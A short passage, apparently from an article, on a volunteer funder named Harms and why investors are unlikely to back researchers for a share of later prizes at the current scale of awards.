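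Harms would like investors to back researchers in return for a share of later prizes. The certificate trials suggest that few would do so at the present scale. Even if investors received all of the $75,000 he had awarded by September, it would have to cover their failures as well as their successes, and they would be relying on the taste of one volunteer whose fund may not last. Investors would have more reason to take part if a group of funders committed several million dollars a year to finished work for several years, but until then researchers will need someone else to fund their work upfront.
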